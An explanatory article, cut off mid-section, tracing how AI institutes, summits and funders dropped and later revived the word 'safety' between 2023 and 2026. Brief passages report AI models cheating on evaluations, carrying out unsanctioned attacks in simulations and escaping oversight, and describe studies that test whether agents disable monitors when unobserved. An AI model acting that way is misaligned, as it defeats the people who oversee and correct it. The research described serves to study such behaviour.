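# The retreat from the word "safety" in AI research funding and policy

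## What "safety" named, and when officials stopped using it

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm can come from accidents, misuse, social effects such as discrimination, or loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily correct. Users of the term have never agreed on which of these it includes, but governments adopted it anyway. In 2023 Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute, a public body whose technical staff test advanced models. In November 2024 the two countries joined Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission in an international network of such bodies.

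In February 2025 officials began removing "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The American one has been renamed twice, and neither new name includes the word. Research funders and some AI companies also shifted their vocabulary towards security, reliability, standards, measurement or innovation, though some institutions have since returned to "safety". The central question is whether the work stayed the same under the new names, or whether the names have gradually changed which problems people study, fund and hire for.

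### What the labels cover

In 2024, officials used "safety" broadly and stated few limits on what it covered. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) committed members to advancing AI safety, helping governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and proposing ways to reduce them. It did not list specific harms, but it named security, inclusivity and trust alongside safety, apparently as related goals. The US institute, which sits inside the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used equally broad language. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST (2024) announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release so that the parties could study "capabilities and safety risks"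 together, but it did not specify which risks. The British institute's remit was more concrete. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) recalled that it set out to tackle AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and the possibility of humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias.

"Security" is narrower than "safety" because it ordinarily needs an adversary. The field covers both attacks on AI systems and the use of AI to attack other people. NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of the first kind in November, sorting attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, mainly had the second kind in mind when he explained the British renaming to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.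 His examples, in Kyle (2025), were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve someone who intends the harm.

Reliability concerns whether a system does its job consistently, including when inputs vary or conditions get worse, and it applies even when no one is attacking the system. Researchers who work on failures can use the term without taking a position on catastrophe or politics. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, responds to the US institute's request for views on how to run automated benchmark tests. It presents the researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and argues that reliability bears directly on how to run such tests.

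Standards are agreed documents on how to describe, test or manage a technology. A NIST report on evaluating standards lists the areas that urgently need them: terminology, testing methods, risk management, security and privacy, transparency, and practices for training data. It gives their goals as promoting innovation, competition and public trust, and minimising harm. A standards body can therefore do a good deal of safety work. But a testing standard mostly specifies how to run a test, and somebody still has to decide which harms to test for.

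The same difficulty arises with "measurement", the word the international network chose when it dropped "safety". In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agreed that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. They left open whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm. An institute with "safety" in its name took measurements because of some such theory.

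"Innovation" refers to a benefit, the faster development and wider use of AI, and not to any class of harm. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists "accelerating innovation" as one of three pillars of the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025. The word alone gives researchers no grounds for studying a danger, so officials usually pair it with a protective term. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on an executive order of June 2026, pairs it with "security". Officials were already pairing "innovation" with "safety" before the renamings, when they replaced "safety" with other terms. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute in 2024, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation" when she announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

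### Three projects under these labels

Human uplift studies can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as an evaluation in the style of a randomised controlled trial. Experimenters randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with ordinary sources such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same tasks, which for a pathogen would be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If 30 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift would be ten percentage points, before allowing for chance.

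This project fits "safety" and "security" equally well. The British remit of 2023 included biological weapons, and so does Kyle's list of 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the renamed US institute, lists biosecurity among the risks the institute is to focus on. The project also fits "standards". In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the institute asked for public comment on a draft guide to uplift testing. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that the US executive branch now uses for AI.) A team doing this work could have kept the same protocol through every renaming. "Reliability" is the only label that fits badly, since a model can be reliable and still help people who want to poison others.

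An audit for racial bias fits less easily under "security" than it did under "safety". The auditor might give a system pairs of records that differ only in race and compare the decisions, or compare error rates between groups in decisions from real use. Such audits had a place under "safety", if a marginal one. Meyer reports that the UK institute had addressed the danger of AI reinforcing social biases in transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such topics. "Security" implies an adversary, and these audits don't involve one. The auditor could ask whether a hostile party had planted the bias in the training data, but that would be a different study, and it would miss unintended discrimination.

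The UK government stated in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In his letter, Kyle mentions other programmes that deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, so the audit lost its place at the institute but not necessarily all public support. The auditor could also describe the audit as a test of "reliability", presenting unequal error rates as a fault in performance. That works for a face recognition system that fails more often on dark skin, but less well for a hiring tool that consistently reproduces an employer's past discrimination.

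The hardest project to place is a study of whether a model pursues aims of its own. Researchers typically put an AI agent in a simulated workplace, give it a task, and set up the situation so that a forbidden action, such as switching off a monitor, would help it. They vary whether the agent has reason to think anyone is watching, and examine what it does. Such a study belongs to alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and it needed no special defence when it was classed as "safety".

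To count as "security" research, the study does need an adversary. No person in it means any harm, so the term has to be broad enough to treat the model itself as the adversary. Kyle used it that broadly in his letter, where he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. But Meyer, reporting the announcement ten days earlier, had concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". An informed reader could not tell from the new name whether it covered this work.

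American wording leaves similar room for argument. CAISSI's task list includes looking for "covert, malicious behavior", but in the systems of foreign adversaries, and concentrating on "demonstrable risks". A sceptical manager could use the second phrase against research on behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. But the same page features a research post about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from the agency's cybersecurity programme, groups attacks on AI systems with harms from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". There is therefore some official precedent on both sides of the Atlantic for stretching the word this way, but it depends on how particular officials read the word, and their successors may read it differently.

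### The renamings, 2023 to 2026

The international AI summits dropped "safety" from their names, as the institutes did. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists four summits, held at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and the British government launched its institute there, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, which he recalled as the title of the earlier conference.

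MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* traces the US institute to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and ExecutiveGov (2025) covered its first name change. The latest wording follows from the White House's September 2026 order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which the U.S. Department of Commerce summarises on its *Super Intelligence* page.

| Date | Change | Source |
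|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The US government creates the AI Safety Institute | MeriTalk |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches its AI Safety Institute | eWeek |
| May 2024 | Governments meet at the AI Seoul Summit | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| 21 November 2024 | Ten members launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
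| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris | UK government |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute | UK government |
| June 2025 | The US Commerce Department renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | ExecutiveGov |
| By February 2026 | The network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | UK AI Security Institute |
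| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi | Nolan |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| By November 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST |

### Five things to check after a renaming

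A new title is weak evidence about the work itself. Readers can assess what a renaming changed by checking the name, mandate, funding, staff and output.

Recording the name change is the easy part. The record should give the old and new words, the date, who ordered the change, and what stayed the same. The UK institute, for example, kept the initials AISI when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name.

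A mandate is the official statement of what a body should and should not work on. An explicit exclusion restricts a body more than an omission does. The British government explicitly ruled out a focus on bias, whereas CAISI's task list doesn't mention bias, which leaves a determined official some room to work on it. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task that suits diplomats more than people who test models and could take up the same staff's time.

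Money here means budgets and grant calls, the published invitations that set out a funder's topics and criteria. Grants run for years, so research approved under an old call can continue long after the funder stops inviting more of it. A fair check separates these older grants from new awards.

The evidence on staffing comes from job advertisements, new teams and departures. On the day it renamed its AI Safety Institute, the British government also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. If the institute's total headcount is growing, a new team may not take staff from the others.

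Output covers the tests, guidance and papers that a body publishes. NIST's list of recent AI items includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a joint exercise by the British and American institutes, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and the uplift draft. The list is good evidence that capability testing continued after officials dropped the word "safety", but much weaker evidence about what disappeared, because it can't include studies that nobody proposed. Identifying what disappeared requires comparing output, topic by topic, with the years before the renaming.

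The five also move at different speeds. A minister can change a name and a mandate in a morning, while publications reflect funding and hiring decisions from a year or more before. A check in the first few months will therefore tend to find little change.

### Relabelling or agenda drift

On one view, these changes rename a body or project and leave its work the same. Kyle stated that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise maintained that its focus had been on security from the start. There is also a practical argument for renaming, since a team that keeps the word "safety" when its government dislikes it may lose its budget, and dropping the word lets the team go on testing models. The uplift study supports this view about as well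 as any single project could. The international network also supports it, because it changed its name and kept all ten members.

Critics expected agenda drift, a gradual change in the questions people study, fund and hire for. This can happen without anyone cancelling a project. A new name alters what ministers expect of a body, and officials then write the mandate to match. Grant calls follow the mandate, applicants shape their proposals to the calls, and managers hire people who suit the winning proposals. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, took this view in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, interpreting the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted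 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, as "deeply concerned". He told Meyer that a "more pared back approach" could fail to address harms that the government had earlier promised to tackle.

Both views have a weak point. The British ministers who promised continuity also excluded bias in the same announcement. Those statements are consistent only if bias was never a real part of the institute's work, and the earlier grant invitation is evidence against that. The critics spoke within days of the renaming and were mostly predicting decisions about money and staff that nobody had yet made.

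It is also hard to tell whether a new name changes the research. A government that renames an institute has usually changed its priorities already, and might have redirected the research without changing the name. Britain introduced the new name and the new exclusion on the same day, so their timing cannot show which of them affected the research. Better evidence would come from cases where officials changed the wording but not the tasks, or where a funder reworded a call for proposals and applicants changed their research in response.

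## Why institutions drop the word, and why some have taken it up again

### How the word became costly

Some Republicans in Congress were linking federal AI safety work to censorship before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. That September Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, wrote to the head of RAND, a research organisation, about its part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Among other things, he asked for every federal grant and contract since January 2021 relating to "misinformation, malinformation, disinformation, or AI", according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). His request grouped funding for AI research with funding for the study of false claims online.

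Cruz also made the charge of censorship against NIST. One of its programmes had testers probe AI products for risks that included offensive and hateful speech, and MeriTalk reported that he saw this as the beginnings of a "censorship apparatus for AI". A report from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as a precedent. Congress had created the agency with support from both parties, and the report said the Biden administration had turned it into a censor of social media.

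Vice-President JD Vance made the argument to an international audience at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He set out four aims: to keep American AI the world's standard, to avoid regulation that could kill a young industry, to keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and to look after workers (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He treated safety mostly as an obstacle to these aims. He told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. His examples of ideological control included image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man and European rules on misinformation.

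Near the end of his speech, Vance said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He had earlier distinguished protecting a child from an online predator, which he supported, from preventing an adult from seeing an opinion that a government considers misinformation. His supporters gave more weight to the rest of the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of "speech-limiting" and precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

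Within about a week, the word "safety" looked risky to people whose jobs depended on it. Axios reported that the Trump administration was targeting the US institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who made up most of the staff because the institute was so new. Axios could not establish whether officials objected to the institute's subject or found its staff the easiest to dismiss. That uncertainty was reason enough for a manager elsewhere to avoid "safety" when naming a programme.

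### Four motives for a renaming

An official who drops the word "safety" may want to protect existing work from hostile superiors, announce new priorities, describe the work more exactly, or please industry. The press release could read the same in every case, so evidence of the motive has to come from what officials and companies did before and after the release.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
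|---|---|---|
| Protecting the work | Staff or allies propose the new name, and projects carry on under it | The hostile superior chooses the name, or projects end |
| Announcing new priorities | New exclusions, budgets or posts arrive with the name | Output stays the same, topic by topic, for several years |
| Describing the work more exactly | Officials define the new term, and it fits existing projects better | Officials stretch the new term over projects that it does not fit |
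| Pleasing industry | Companies lobby for the change beforehand, and officials drop work that companies dislike | Officials stay on course after companies start asking for something else |

Some early American evidence suggests that dropping the word was meant to protect the institute. In February 2025 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, planned to reintroduce a bill to rename the US institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and Axios noted that earlier renaming legislation had support from both parties. The idea therefore predates Trump's return to office, and legislators who wanted to abolish the institute would have had no reason to rename it. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who announced the renaming that took place, belonged to the administration that had threatened the staff. Employees may still have welcomed the new name as protection, even though the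 people they feared had chosen it.

In an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) interpreted Lutnick's choice as an announcement that speed and global competitiveness would come ahead of long-term risk and public accountability. This is plausible and fits the Vance speech, but Carvao wrote about a month after the renaming and was largely inferring the priorities from the name.

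The wish for a more exact word is a poor explanation of the American title, since "standards and innovation" describes a test for biological weapons risk less well than "safety" did. It is a better explanation in Britain, where "security" suits work on weapons and cyber-attacks. But Kyle also applied "security" to the models themselves, and stretching the word that way counts against exactness as the motive.

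The Chamber of Commerce's approval came after the speech, so it is evidence that many businesses liked the change, but much weaker evidence that officials made the change for them. Vance described safety rules as something the dominant companies wanted. Later events are more informative. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI executives asking for formal rules by June 2026, after the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. The industry had donated heavily to Trump, yet the name his administration gave the institute that autumn still left out "safety". If officials had originally dropped the word to please these companies, they had not yet responded to the change in the companies' wishes by then.

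### The case for renaming

A testing institute has staff who know how to measure what a model can do and agreements that let them examine models before release. Both would take years to rebuild. If a government would close the institute over the word "safety", the institute's supporters should give up the word. A former senior Commerce Department official made part of this argument to Axios, saying that being "allergic" to "safety" might do little harm in the short term, but that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous later.

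Some safety advocates accepted the change from "safety" to "security". The Center for AI Policy published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day Britain announced its AI institute's new name. The group thought it would be "fine" for American policymakers to copy the British, and a waste of time to argue about the name, provided that the US institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults in AI systems.

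Opponents of renaming focus on that proviso, because an institute can survive and still lose what made it worth saving. By November 2026 the renamed US institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), says the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't refute the survival argument, since the institute might have closed in 2025 under its old name, but it does lower the value of what the renaming saved. The word "security" doesn't reliably protect an agency either. Cruz's committee accused the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency of censorship even though the word is in its name.

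Another argument for renaming is that "safety" covered too many unlike things. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) applied it to a self-driving car stopping at a red light, a medical tool recognising symptoms, deepfakes, biased decisions, and "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the term, likewise finds no consensus on which research topics belong under it, even though grantmakers fund the area by that name. Using one label for everything also creates a political problem, because a senator who objects to tests for hateful speech may end up opposing the body that tests whether models will help with nerve agents.

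The usual reply is that a vague term needs a definition, because replacing it only moves the vagueness elsewhere. *What Is AI Safety?* argues for a broad definition based on preventing harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends keeping both terms, so that safety rules can cover testing before release and security rules can cover cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. This is a good argument for precise terms, but it does not support an institute that does both jobs and has only "security" in its name. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, was wary of sorting problems too strictly in either direction. He told Axios that trying to label one problem as bias and another as content could quickly get out of control.

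Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, went further and argued that "safety" misdescribes the problem. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), he compared AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it for something. He conceded that an aeroplane is different, because a badly built one may crash even with a skilled pilot, but he thought AI was more like a laptop. He preferred "responsible AI", which puts the duty on the people who build and use applications.

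The Center for AI Policy used the same aeroplane analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. It argued that worrying only about misuse is like asking only who the pilot is and ignoring the condition of the aircraft. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an AI system can cause serious harm when everyone operating it means well, and less about words. Ng's analogy was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now. Campaigners described the incidents of summer 2026 as models escaping human oversight, and some of those incidents involved unreleased models that the public could not yet misuse.

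### The case for keeping it

The people who fund, regulate and judge AI know what "safe" means in ordinary life. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports a poll in which 79 percent of voters wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 57 percent wanted more government oversight even if it slowed progress. Courts have a working idea of safety too. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, for instance, treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Journalists have also kept the word. Headlines on the Associated Press story of November 2026 still referred to the US "center for AI safety" more than a year after officials had dropped that name.

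The poll is weaker support than it first appears. Demand Progress campaigns for regulation, and a result about proving systems "safe" doesn't show whether voters would have answered differently about "secure" or "reliable" systems. Legislators also understood the word in incompatible ways. Cruz thought a federal "safety" agenda could lead to a framework for policing speech. In February 2025, Sestito had worried that the public would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as had happened with social media, although the field also covers work such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

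Other defenders of the word argue, on tactical grounds, that dropping it concedes the point. Carvao held that language "is never neutral" in AI governance. Ng, who wanted to drop the word, agreed that "language shapes thought". If they are right, a manager who deletes "safety" to save this year's budget also makes it easier for the next minister to believe that safety was never a serious subject.

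Opponents can also attack the work under its new label. Ng's preferred replacement, "responsible AI", was already suspect in Washington. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz complained of the US institute's consortium of outside members and its promotion of "fairness" and "so-called 'trustworthy and responsible AI'", so a programme that had switched from "safety" to "responsible AI" to avoid his attention would have gained very little.

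Researchers have, however, changed labels before without abandoning the work. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes a researcher who told its author that they did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author, who had noted in a 2021 thesis that "alignment" was overtaking "safety" as the name for technical work on catastrophic risk, remarked that five years earlier the researcher might have said the reverse. The anecdote suggests that these words acquire reputations quickly and that those reputations can change. It also gives some support to people who would keep "safety", because it shows a specialist repeating outsiders' low opinion of the word. *Don't call it AI alignment* argues that "AI safety" is the plainer term because, if the aim is to keep humanity in control of its future, a stranger can understand that from "AI safety" but not from "alignment".

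### The return of the word in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 many people outside the US executive branch were using "safety" again. On 15 September the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), that the technology industry was urgently warning of harm while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. The next day the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with other organisations, ranging from Public Citizen to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers, and asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by government, and for compulsory independent audits.

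Gold (2026) described the mood in Washington that month as "AI panic" in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, a report for the news site Semafor. But in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) found the administration unmoved. The report contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping, and called the White House and its allies "lonely" in opposing ground rules.

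France then put the word into a diplomatic text. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron, who had hosted the AI Action Summit 21 months earlier, issued the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyber-attacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They also promise to comply strictly with "rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

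The list of signatories varies by publisher and date, though the United States is absent from both versions cited here. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Canada's version, in Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and Canada said others could still join.

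The Paris Call only partly restored the earlier use of "safety". It is weak as regulation, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it "lacks teeth". Its "safety" is also narrower than the 2023 version, since the text mentions neither bias nor misinformation. The word returned alongside "security" and did not replace it. Britain signed, according to the Dutch list of signatories, but its own institute remained the AI Security Institute.

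The Center for AI Policy observed that English is unusual in separating safety from security, and that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) also uses one noun, *sécurité*, in its title, although its opening sentence uses two adjectives, *sûre* and *sécurisée*. To a French reader, therefore, the title did not bring back a missing word.

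In the United States, campaigners turned to the next Congress, in which Democrats are due to take the majority in January 2027. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported before the election that a group called Guardrails Action was threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulations. Design It For Us' petition *Tell Congress* uses the slogan "We need AI safety" and asks for safety standards, auditors inside companies, and regulators with the power to block dangerous models. Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, also called for safety standards. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) connected this call with the coalition's hopes for more consumer protection under the Democrats.

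### Party or news

Changes of government explain the retreat fairly well in the United States but poorly elsewhere. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and Vice President Vance was disparaging the word within weeks, although members of both parties had backed a renaming while Biden was still president. A Labour government renamed the British institute, perhaps to adjust to Washington. That explanation is harder to apply to France, which had chosen the title "AI Action Summit" before Vance arrived to speak there.

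Events in the news explain the word's return better than changes of party do. Macron presided over both the summit that left "safety" out of its title and the Paris Call that included it, so a change of party cannot be the reason in his case. The American groups that wrote to the Senate in September did so about seven weeks before the election, while Republicans held the majority. The companies' motives are harder to interpret. Their leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress by early October, as Gold reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026), and those who signed in Paris knew the election result. But some executives had wanted formal rules since June because they found the government's improvised controls worse.

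The White House is the best case for separating the two explanations, because its officials saw the same incidents as everyone else and did not change their position. Trump issued his "super intelligence" order when alarm was at its height. Alarming news apparently led campaigners, companies and foreign governments to use the word "safety" again, but not officials whose own party had spent two years attacking it.

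The new Congress will be a harder test of whether events can outweigh party. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) noted that any AI bill will have to survive a presidential veto, and hoped that this would keep the law light. A statute with binding "safety standards" would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. His signature would be stronger evidence that events had outweighed party than anything that happened in 2026.

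## The United Kingdom: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain is the best place to apply the five checks on name, mandate, money, staff and output, because its institute has published fairly steadily through fifteen months under the old name and almost twenty-two under the new one. Its funding continued, its technical staff grew, and its research on loss of control expanded along with its research on cyber-attacks. It also gave up responsibility for bias in advanced models, which had been part of its founding remit but had never been the subject of a post on its blog.

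### The mandate before and after

The institute's founding remit was very broad. The UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the new body would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In its policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) named four areas for early testing and expected the list to grow.

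One of the four was "societal impacts", which covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination. DSIT also suggested that staff might develop methods to reduce the "filter bubble" effect of personalised assistants and techniques for finding bias in training data, so the remit included both testing for bias and building tools to counter it.

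The later renaming seems inconsistent with DSIT's definitions in that paper. It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and included physical, psychological, social and economic harms. AI security meant protecting AI systems from people who want to disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them. On those definitions, most of what Peter Kyle called "security" in February 2025 had been "safety" in 2023, because crimes such as using a chatbot to plan a fraud mainly harm people rather than the AI system. The government had widened "security" to mean something close to "serious harm". GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, which draws on an interview with the former staff member Peter Wallich, likewise connects the new name with a focus on larger-scale risks.

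In May 2025, less than three months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*. This is the best document to compare with the 2023 paper, because it was published after ministers had ruled out a focus on bias.

| Area for testing in 2023 | Examples DSIT gave | Where it went in the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber-crime, biology and chemistry, disinformation campaigns, weapons acquisition | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
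| Societal impacts | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, effects on democracy | Human influence and societal resilience, with no mention of discrimination among the example risks |
| System safety and security | Ways round safeguards, insecure model weights | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-replication, adapting to attempts to intervene | Autonomous systems, control, alignment |

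Three of the four areas survived. Work on loss of control grew from one item on a list in 2023 to three programmes by May 2025: one on whether systems could escape human restraint, one on restraining systems whose aims can't be trusted, and one on alignment.

The losses were all in the social area, but the institute also added work there on societal resilience, which it described as a new activity for 2025. The programme was to study large-scale risks such as overreliance on AI, labour market disruption, critical infrastructure failures and the mass spread of AI-generated content. It would focus on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't control or consent to. A benefits office that used biased software to choose whom to investigate would fit that description well. The agenda gives its risks only as examples, so a researcher could argue for adding discrimination, but an objector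 could cite the ministerial statements of February.

### How the work could "not change" and still lose a subject

Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports Kyle's full assurance that the institute's work wouldn't change "but this renewed focus" would protect citizens from people who use AI against their institutions and way of life. A renewed focus, however, seems to imply at least some change to the work.

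Ten days later Kyle explained the exclusion of bias to Parliament in two different ways. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the team's work as not centred on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which is a claim about what staff were already doing. In his letter to the select committee chair on the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on such issues, which is an instruction about future work.

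The publication record mostly supports the first claim, and so helps to reconcile the exclusion with his promise of continuity. In May 2024 the institute's first technical post reported tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of safeguards. Those subjects fall under three of DSIT's four areas, leaving out societal impacts. None of the 25 posts on the AI Security Institute's blog from before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary.

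In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, was joining as research director to lead its "societal impacts work". It later invited grant applications that could cover bias. The appointment and the grant call suggest that the institute planned to study the subject, though it had not yet published a blog post on it. Kyle could more accurately have promised that existing projects would continue but that this planned work would not get much further at the institute.

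Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the loss of that future work, so the thin publication record doesn't rebut his objection. According to The Independent, he cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms outside the institute. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, argued that if the government stopped asking what training data companies use, the most powerful internet platforms would make those decisions alone.

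AI Now's objection was about the quality of security work. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, feared that officials working "under the banner of security" would examine models piecemeal or superficially and then clear them for defence use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

The institute can't easily meet that condition, because it depends on companies' permission to test unreleased models and has no power to compel access. However, DSIT stated in 2023 that the institute would not designate any system as safe, and the institute's recent publications have included unfavourable findings about its partners' models. In July 2026 it reported cheating by models in all its cyber capability evaluations, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.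 These findings are fair evidence that the institute's scrutiny of models in general is not superficial. They don't show how well it scrutinises the military systems that worried Khlaaf, because its public work includes little about them.

The government responded to the complaint about bias by saying that other programmes dealt with it. Besides the Fairness Innovation Challenge, Kyle pointed to his department's work on AI assurance, which he described as ensuring that the country adopts AI "safely and responsibly". This is a weak reply to Birtwistle's point about the institute, because the institute's main advantage is access to advanced models before release, and Kyle did not claim that either programme had such access.

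His answer also relied on one department doing both jobs. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government was moving the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in a reorganisation that sent other science and digital bodies elsewhere. The fairness work is probably now under a different minister from the institute.

### Money, staff and teams

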